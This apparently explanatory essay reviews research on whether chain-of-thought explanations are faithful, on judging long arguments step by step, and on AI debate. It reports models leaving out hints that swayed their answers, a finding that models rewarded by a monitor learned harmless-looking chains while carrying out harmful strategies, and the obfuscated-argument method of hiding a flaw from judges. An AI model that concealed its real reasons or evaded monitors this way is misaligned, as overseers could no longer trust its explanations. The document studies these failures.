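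Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one hint, they made the correct option have the same letter in every example question that came before the real one. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the real question too, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Barez and colleagues put the effect at up to 36%, but describe this once as a fall in accuracy and once as the share of answers that changed. The two measures can differ because a model can switch from one wrong answer to another.

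The best-known figures come from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models six types of hint, including an expert's opinion and a tag that seemed to contain the answer key. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity probably doesn't explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also found that training with rewards for correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their chains of thought mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

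### Newer models, and why the rates differ so much

Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Five of the types added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers. The models mentioned the hint in their chains of thought in 69.7% of those cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Models mentioned a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

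*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure. In tests of 11 models in December 2025, responses mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials without special instructions, and GPT-5.2's responses in only 2.0%. But these rates include trials where the hint had no effect, and models chose the hinted answer in only about 22% of trials in the main experiment. In one trial where the hint had no effect, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the correct meaning and did not mention the tag. That omission is hardly unfaithful, because the tag did not cause the answer.

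Results for DeepSeek-R1 depend heavily on the method. The 59% in the table comes from Chua and Evans (2025), as Barez and colleagues report it.

| Measurement | DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Mehta, all trials, keyword search | 32.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, changed answers | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, changed answers, one judge model | 74.8% |
| Young, same answers, keywords and then a panel of models | 94.8% |

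Young attributes the gap with Chen and colleagues to more explicit hints, a more generous judge and possible updates to the model. The last two rows differ even though they describe the same chains. The single judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint, while the other method accepted any chain containing a phrase such as "the professor believes". For hints from a professor, the single judge gave 53.9% across all models and the other method gave 97.3%. It seems that nearly all the chains named the professor, but many did not present the opinion as a reason for the answer.

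The gap in Young's data between chains of thought and final answers matters more to ordinary users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, users of a product that hides the raw chain would seldom learn about the hint.

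If a model says afterwards that it noticed a hint, that is weak evidence about how it produced its first answer, because the hint is still in the conversation and the model can find it by rereading the question. When Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in 99.4% of the trials without special instructions. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out, but they may have found some of them only when asked.

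Asking in advance doesn't help much either. Models told to look for hints before answering reported hints in 150 of 220 questions that contained none. In another of Mehta's experiments, models given the same instruction chose the hinted answer in 53.2% of trials, compared with 29.5% without it. Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, which may account for part of the increase. Still, a user who adds "tell me if anything in my question is influencing you" may get a false alarm or a worse answer.

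### The case against relying on the chain

Barez and colleagues conclude from results like these that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy account of how a model works. The strongest version of their argument does not depend on the exact rates. Suppose a model recommends a treatment because of an irrelevant detail in a patient's record, then gives textbook reasons for it. The doctor would see the same text if the textbook reasons had produced the recommendation, so she could not tell the two cases apart by reading it. A better-written explanation would only make her more confident. Even if the model mentioned such details nine times out of ten, she would not know whether this explanation had left one out.

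In one example, someone added a hint to a trigonometry problem saying that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8, apparently because 4 ÷ 5 is 0.8, and so arrived at 4. A reader with a calculator could find that the cosine was wrong, but not why the model had used that value.

In another example, a model writes that the hypotenuse of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. The 13 must have come from something other than the written steps. A careful reader can at least notice the discrepancy, because both numbers are in the text.

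Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treat the chains as a way to interpret models. They would keep the chains for communication, but would also alter or delete steps to test whether the answer changes. They accept that a chain can be useful without matching the model's computation one to one.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts an incomplete explanation as a false one. Any readable text must omit most of a model's parallel computation. If a chain of thought gives some of the real reasons for answering C but doesn't mention the professor, everything in it may still be true of the model.

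They began by repeating the hint test on three small Llama and Gemma models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain did not mention it. They then gave these "unfaithful" chains two other tests:

- They replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. More than 20% of the chains passed in many settings, and 60% in the best one.
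- They trained the model to forget one written step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed when it answered without a chain. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered.

These results show that the chain, or the knowledge in one of its steps, can affect the answer, but not that the chain correctly describes the reasons for the answer.

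The 80% figure is also uncertain, because the model that looked for mentions of the hint was unreliable. Its labels matched the researchers' own reading 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. If these figures all come from the same chains, about 16% of the chains mentioned the hint, so a detector that never reported a mention would have matched the researchers' reading 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the two extra tests on chains without any hint-related words and reached the same conclusions.

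### More attempts at an explanation

If a chain omits the hint only because it is incomplete, another attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated a measure they call faithful@k:

> faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random all omit the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one of them mentions it.

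With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hint was a metadata tag or a pattern of black squares next to the correct options, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three.

A model can score near 90% on faithful@16, almost as well as Gemma did, while omitting the hint nine times out of ten. Suppose 40 responses to a question switch to the hinted answer and only 4 of them mention the hint. Then faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 88%. The score also can't fall as k grows, so it would rise even if the model mentioned the hint at random.

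The difference between hints is more informative, since it suggests that Gemma can often mention a professor's opinion but hardly ever a tag. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight length limits, but their experiment used more responses, not longer ones. An ordinary user reads one response, so faithful@1 best describes her situation.

### Influence that passes through the written steps

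Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument uses causal mediation analysis, which splits a hint's effect into a part that acts on the answer directly and a part that passes through the chain of thought. To separate the two, they paired questions with chains written for a different version of the question, then measured the probability of the hinted answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of the hinted answer |
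|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 35% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 40% |

Each effect is a difference from the first row:

> direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain) = 35% − 10% = 25 points
>
> indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain) = 40% − 10% = 30 points

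With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The chains carried part of the hint's influence even though they never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was usually larger when a metadata tag gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was usually larger with the black squares. A larger model, Qwen3 32B, had a negative indirect effect with the tag, which means its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

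This is good evidence that written steps sometimes affect the answer, rather than always being added after the decision. But a chain can have a large effect and still mislead. After reading the professor's opinion, a model might write a one-sided case for C that pushes it towards C, and a reader would not learn why the case was one-sided. Barez and colleagues also distinguish a chain that affects the answer from one that states everything relevant to it.

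The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that a chain's failure to mention a hint does not prove the chain unfaithful. For some purposes, though, an omission is as bad as a false statement. If an applicant's nationality decided her case, an explanation that omits it is misleading, even if the reasons it gives also played a part.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

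In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to similar questions, a property called simulatability. Suppose a model reads a description of a patient, answers that he has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, guesses what the first will answer about a similar but older patient, once with only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. A good explanation should improve the guess by showing how much age affects the first model's answers.

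The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, the questions in a pair were real cases that differed in at most two details. Five language models served as predictors, so the results don't show how well people would do. The main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

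> normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them:

> (0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 ÷ 0.2750 = 34.7%

On balance, the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0% for the tiny Qwen3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worse, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the predictions worse.

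An explanation can help people predict a model's next answer without correctly describing how the model produces it. Claude 3.5 Haiku falsely claimed that it carried the 1 when adding, but anyone who believed this would correctly predict its answer to every sum it gets right.

Mayne and colleagues also compared the Qwen3 models' final-answer explanations with their raw chains of thought. The explanations gave larger gains, although they averaged 135 words and the chains 722. Young found that chains mention hints far more often than final answers do. A user who wants to predict the model may therefore prefer the short explanation, while someone looking for an improper influence should read the chain if it is available.

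### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Models explained | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
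| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those from other models, even stronger ones, and the difference was more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the benefit came from what another model could work out from the question and the answer.

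The remaining advantage could have several causes. An explanation that comes before the answer can shape it, and the researchers tested both orders. A model's explanation may also draw on the same learned associations as its answers, such as a link between age and heart disease, even if the model has no access to how it produced this answer.

### Reports that shift with the wording

Neither test suits a report such as "I feel stuck", which names no reason and predicts no particular answer. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a data-entry task that rejected every submission. The models had to rate their strain from 1 to 7 with each action. They could also use a tool described as resetting them to a neutral state, though it had no effect on the task.

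After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average. Ratings fell less when the tool had a neutral description, and the soothing description produced the full effect even when the tool returned a plain message. Szeider allows that the ratings might accurately reflect an internal state that the wording changed. Even then, the ratings would be a poor guide to how the task was going, since no run succeeded.

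### Training models to match their own descriptions

Developers can also try to train models to give explanations that match their behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately. It can miss a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, because each answer may look reasonable alone. They propose scoring groups of related answers together. In the simplest version, a group scores 0 if its answers are consistent and −1 if they are not.

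The same idea works for self-explanations. Suppose a model says it considers rents affordable up to 30% of income. Trainers could ask it about rents at 25%, 29% and 33% of income and penalise any answer that breaks the rule. The model could improve its score by describing its behaviour more accurately or by changing its behaviour to fit the description. Consistency alone doesn't make the answers good, since a model that said it considers every rent affordable, and answered accordingly, would score perfectly. Pres and colleagues therefore combine the consistency score with ordinary training. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

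Training can also make chains of thought less informative. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which models were rewarded for chains that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while still carrying out a harmful strategy. Figures that OpenAI published in September 2026 show that GPT-6 Astra adapts its reasoning text to instructions far more often than its predecessor.

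### A good average and a bad case

Predictors made about a third fewer errors when they had GPT-5.2's explanations, yet the model's responses mentioned planted hints in only 2.0% of Mehta's trials. These results are compatible, even allowing for the second figure's weaknesses. Hints from professors and answer keys are rare in ordinary questions, so an explanation can leave them out and still describe how the model usually weighs age or income.

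In the prediction test, all five predictors were wrong about the same 7.7% of question pairs even after reading GPT-5.2's explanations, though they might have been wrong about some of these without the explanations too. In one pair, the first question described a car that would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle predicts that it would continue straight again, and the explanation had not mentioned gender. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each version, so the change may have been partly due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

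An auditor can use the same kind of swap without trusting any explanation. If she suspects a model penalized an applicant for their nationality, she can resubmit the application with only the nationality changed. She should run each version several times in new conversations, because answers vary. If the outcomes differ consistently, nationality affects the decision, whatever reasons the model gives. If they don't, she has evidence against a large effect of nationality on this application, but she has learned nothing about the details she didn't change.

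## Long arguments judged one step at a time

Changing one detail of an application can show what influenced a model's decision, but not whether an argument is sound. Some arguments are also too long for one person to follow. One way to check them is to give each step to a different judge and combine the verdicts. Theoria does this with language models. Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tried it with human judges in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020).

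### Judging claims about film reviews

For each argument, an Ought employee read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims that were each supported by short quotations. Someone else who had read the review added quotations to undermine each step.

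Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotations. At least four people judged each step, and none of them saw the review.

Ought combined the judges' estimates for each step by taking a percentile and comparing it with a threshold. A low percentile gives the most sceptical judges the most weight. An argument passed only if every step passed.

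The main test had 49 arguments with 207 steps. For comparison, other judges saw the claims with no evidence, or with quotations but no subclaims.

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

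In the last row, 10 of the 11 claims that passed were true, but the procedure also rejected 14 true claims. Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each row after seeing the data. The results in the last two rows are too close to show that the subclaims helped, especially since some judges of the full arguments had more text to read.

The judges did catch some bad arguments. In nine of the 25 arguments for false claims, at least one step had a 25th-percentile estimate below 25%. Only one of the 24 arguments for true claims had a step that weak.

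Other settings gave quite different results:

| Percentile | Threshold | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Suppose four judges rate a step at 20%, 70%, 85% and 90%. The step fails under the first setting, where the 1st percentile is 21.5%, but passes under the other two, where the percentiles are 57.5% and 77.5%. Ought's judges often disagreed this much about the same evidence, so a verdict could depend on which setting the researchers chose.

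### What the judges could not see

With the middle setting, Ought counted nine false claims that passed. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked a missing piece of evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics was what pleased him. In fact, he admired its artistic treatment of history. Theoria looks for hidden premises of this kind. The person writing rebuttals could not point this one out, because rebuttals had to be quotations, and the review contained no sentence about what the reviewer had left unsaid.

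Other steps misled the judges because they quoted the text out of context. One argument claimed that a film was about high-school activists, and quoted the review's descriptions of "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them had finished college. But the clues to their age were scattered through the review and hard to fit into a short quotation.

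The same problem made judges reject true claims. One review described a woman's day: a racist patient at work, a driver revving a smoky truck, a stranger who spoiled the plot of her book. The paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes the film, though no single sentence reveals much about its quality. A judge who read the paragraph could see this in a minute, but an argument made of short quotations can hardly show it. Mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections, so better preparation would have avoided some of them.

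### How judging errors add up

Ought's arguments averaged only about four steps. If a judge is right about each step 80% of the time and the errors are independent, she gets all four steps right 41% of the time. Longer arguments need much better judges. With 100 steps, each judged correctly 99% of the time:

> 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To get all 100 right nine times out of ten, she would need to be right about 99.9% of the time on each step.

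Under Ought's rule that every step must pass, most of these errors make the procedure too strict. A judge who judges each step correctly 99% of the time would accept a sound 100-step argument only 37% of the time. If one step were flawed, she would accept the argument only if she missed the flaw and accepted every other step, which happens about 0.4% of the time. If sound and flawed arguments are equally common, an argument that passes is therefore very likely to be sound. Rejection is much weaker evidence of a flaw, since nearly two in three sound arguments are also rejected.

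These figures depend heavily on whether the judge's errors are independent. Suppose she misunderstands the topic in 1% of arguments and gets every step wrong, but gets every step right in the rest. She is still right about each step 99% of the time, and she also gets all 100 steps right 99% of the time. If she instead made exactly one mistake in every argument, she would never get all 100 right.

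Correlated errors do more harm when several people judge the same step. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the other four judges add nothing. On most steps, the average estimate from Ought's judges was above 50% even when the claim was false, and a larger panel reading the same quotations would probably have leaned the same way. Asking one model to check a step five times has a similar weakness, because the model can miss the same problem in every run.

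### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

A person can judge a flawed argument without checking every step if someone can point to the bad one. AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, relies on this. Two models defend opposite answers to a question. When one gives an argument, the other picks a step to dispute. The first model defends that step with smaller steps, and the models repeat the process until a person can judge the disputed step. In a debate about a large piece of software, the final question might be which version of a code library is installed, which a person can check without reading the rest of the software.

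In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe testing this idea with people as debaters and judges. The questions came from physics, and the judges had passed a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and as far as they could tell, such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied.

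Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, though nobody has published what they are. The honest debater claims that the number is not prime and supports this with a mathematical test. The simplest such test uses the fact that if an odd number n is prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation proves this without revealing the factors 3 and 5.

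The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor below its square root, so the debater divides the numbers up to that point into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. The honest debater knows that one is false, but she would have to factor the number to say which. She can only pick a range at random, and her opponent then divides that range into ten smaller ones. If every range were divided this way, three rounds in total would produce 1,000 claims, 999 of them true.

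The honest debater can say only that there must be a flaw somewhere in her opponent's argument. Her opponent can say the same about the long proof that her test is reliable. The judge sees two long arguments, and almost any step the judge checks in either one is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that mistakes in a proof of the test would be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so the failure to find one counts in her favour. In physics, however, she may be suspicious only because she has solved many problems and this approach feels wrong, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

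They also give a general recipe from logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that neither side can settle, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions, A and "if A, then F", is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new claim whose truth is unknown. Each round doubles the number of assertions but leaves only one of them false, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions and one flaw. In ordinary language, A must also be relevant to F for "if A, then F" to sound reasonable.

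Honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two for comparison, and one had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater at the end. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable. So the honest argument could lose for the reasons in the previous calculation, even though every step was correct.

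The evidence for the problem comes from a small group of debaters who had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so it is unclear how often a fresh reader would find them. They concluded that a debate can establish an argument only if the argument is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. Random checks also depend on the number of flaws. Checking 50 of 1,000 steps would find a single flaw only 5% of the time, but would almost certainly find at least one if 100 steps were flawed.

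### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. They call the debaters Alice and Bob. A round goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, and can also describe how they depend on one another.
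3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses in the same proportion if she is wrong. In the last round, a person judges whether Bob was off. In earlier rounds, Bob's answer is compared with his own estimates for the next set of subclaims, so contradicting himself can lower his reward.

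In the RSA example, Bob can run the same test as the honest debater. He gives the claim that the number is prime a probability near zero. He then gives each of Alice's ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor, and adds that exactly one of them contains one. Suppose Alice picks a range and claims that 90% is too low. If the range has no factor she gains 0.1, and if it has one she loses 0.9. Unless she knows where the factor is, her expected reward is:

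> 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing by obfuscating, and she also misses the opening reward, which depends on whether her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that leave a dishonest Alice with almost no advantage on average. He needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round must have few subclaims.

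Bob could also abuse the rules, by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims of a correct argument. To prevent this, the honest prover needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. Suppose that each subclaim's answer differs from the truth with probability at most ε. The argument is "ρ-stable" if, however those errors are related:

> P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of them do. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. Picking the two at random gives each of the eight a 25% chance of being overturned, while the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 1 / 0.25 = 4. Now suppose a conclusion needs all twelve of its subclaims to be true. Overturning any one of them changes the conclusion. Picking that one at random gives each subclaim a 1 in 12 chance of being overturned,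 so ρ is 12.

Every argument is stable to some degree, because ρ never has to be larger than the number of subclaims. A smaller ρ is better, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward with d rounds is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Over three rounds, that is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 but 1/20,736 for a ρ of 12. With a smaller reward, the models need many more debates to learn that honesty is rewarded.

The condition is plausible for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, such as the drug studies. A stable argument can still be wrong if its subclaims are wrong, for example because all the studies used the same faulty test. The condition is much less plausible for mathematical proofs, where every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, whose kernel can check the proofs. The honest physics arguments of Barnes and Christiano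 also depended on most of their steps, so they would probably fail the condition unless someone could rewrite them to rely on independent lines of evidence.

The protocol does not distinguish correct but unstable arguments from obfuscated ones. It rejects both, which is safe but leaves the question unanswered. The honest prover must also know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many debates, so any single verdict may be wrong. It also assumes that the person who judges the last step has no consistent bias like the one among Ought's judges. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that three additional authors had found in the main theorem. The paper contains no experiments with language models, and no one yet knows how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

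### Subquestions in separate conversations

Ought's judges lacked information they needed because they saw steps out of context. Taking steps out of context can also remove information that should have no influence, such as a user's guess at the answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a model related to Claude 1.3 in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023).

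One of their questions is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model wrote two subquestions, about when each band formed. It answered each in a new conversation that did not contain the original question, giving 1996 and 2004. It then received the original question with both answers and replied yes. The researchers compared this method with an ordinary chain of thought, and with subquestions answered one after another in a single conversation.

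| Result over 1,200 questions | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one conversation | Subquestions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after someone put a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Using separate conversations lowered accuracy by about four points, but the final answer depended more on the written reasoning, and a user's wrong suggestion reduced accuracy less than half as much. The suggestion still had some effect, perhaps because the model saw the original question again when it combined the answers. The methods did not clearly differ under another bias, in which the correct answer to every example question was "A".

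The single conversation did much better than a chain of thought on the second measure but worse on the third. A written step can therefore affect the answer and still be biased, as were the steps in the chains of thought that were influenced by a professor's hint but didn't mention it. Like Ought's short quotations, the separate conversations sometimes lacked necessary context, because the model wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

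These results come from one old model. Young summarises later work that found three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But that work used only hints in which the user suggested an answer, on a single set of exam questions, and did not test separate conversations. Newer models still fail to mention many hints, so separating the subquestions might still help, but the resulting loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller now.

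### When smaller steps do not help

Ought proposed dividing difficult steps into simpler ones. This helps only if the error rate per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. Splitting a step that judges get right 95% of the time into five that they get right 99% of the time doesn't improve accuracy, since 0.99⁵ is also about 95%. Judges also see less context with each smaller step, so a judge who could recognize a reviewer's irony in a paragraph may miss it in a single sentence.

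Some answers cannot be checked in steps of any size. A claim about the tone of a review may depend on the whole review, so a reader would do better to read it than to judge twenty quotations. An argument about icebergs may break down into steps that each make sense alone, but there may be too many to check, and a layperson may not be able to be certain enough about a few of them. An expert may still be justified in believing the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be 90% sure of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence often comes from experience with similar cases.

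A user who cannot check all of a model's long argument on such a question should therefore give it little weight, even if the ten steps she has read are correct. She also shouldn't reject the answer just because she doubts one step, since a careful judge will doubt at least one step in most sound arguments of 100 steps. A shorter argument based on several independent pieces of evidence would be more useful to her, and she can ask the model whether there is one.

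## Judgements that a list of reasons does not reproduce

Some judgements, unlike long arguments, don't come with steps a reader can check. A strong chess player may glance at a position and say that White is better, but the reasons she gives ("more space, safer king") may be just as true of a position where White is losing. The chess program AlphaZero is a useful example because researchers can read its internal values and anyone can test its moves by playing on.

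### How AlphaZero judges a position

AlphaZero comes from Google DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, report that it taught itself chess, shogi and Go, and beat a world-champion program in each. It is not a language model and writes no explanations. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), it combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position x and calculates two things:

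> (p, v) = f(x)

Here p gives a probability to each possible move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself and adjusting the network so that p comes closer to the moves played and v to the results. Nobody gives it rules such as "a knight is worth three pawns".

Before each move, the search uses the network many times:

1. It follows the moves that look best so far, with a preference for those that have a high p and those it has seldom tried.
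2. When it reaches a new position, the network calculates p and v for it.
3. It adds v to the running average of each move that led there.
4. After many repetitions, AlphaZero plays the move that the search tried most often.

VentureBeat gives its speed as about 60,000 positions a second, so a one-minute search covers 3.6 million.

A player who wants to know why AlphaZero chose a move can look at its variations, which are sequences of moves and replies. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) prints one for a position where most players would continue attacking Black's king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The main line runs for eight moves and ends with the words "White is better".

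If the line of moves ended in checkmate, a reader who knew the rules could confirm the checkmate. But it ends in a position that has to be evaluated just as the first one did, and AlphaZero again gives only a single number for it. The reader would also need to know why Black has no better replies than those printed.

Variations can still give part of the reason. In another position from the study, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The two resulting positions differ only in that pawn. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved. A player can compare the two positions on a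 board, but the comparison does not explain why a vulnerable king makes up for the lost material.

### What four grandmasters learned from examples

The final version of this study is Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. The researchers wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that were new to people, and to teach those ideas without putting them into words.

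They looked for each idea as a list of weights, v (unrelated to the v above), on the network's internal values. For a line that AlphaZero preferred and one that it rejected, the weights had to satisfy:

> v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of AlphaZero's internal values after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the rejected line. The dot means multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. The weighted sum therefore measures something that stays higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

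Two further tests left fewer than two in 100 candidates. In the first, an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn the idea from example positions and then apply it to new ones, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. In the second, the idea had to fit patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters, all in the top 0.004% of ranked players, then each solved puzzles based on three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea. They studied AlphaZero's moves and variations for those puzzles before solving new ones based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were.

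| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The journal version gives the last result as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points and the preprint's figure of 44% both fit 7 of 16. In total, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52.

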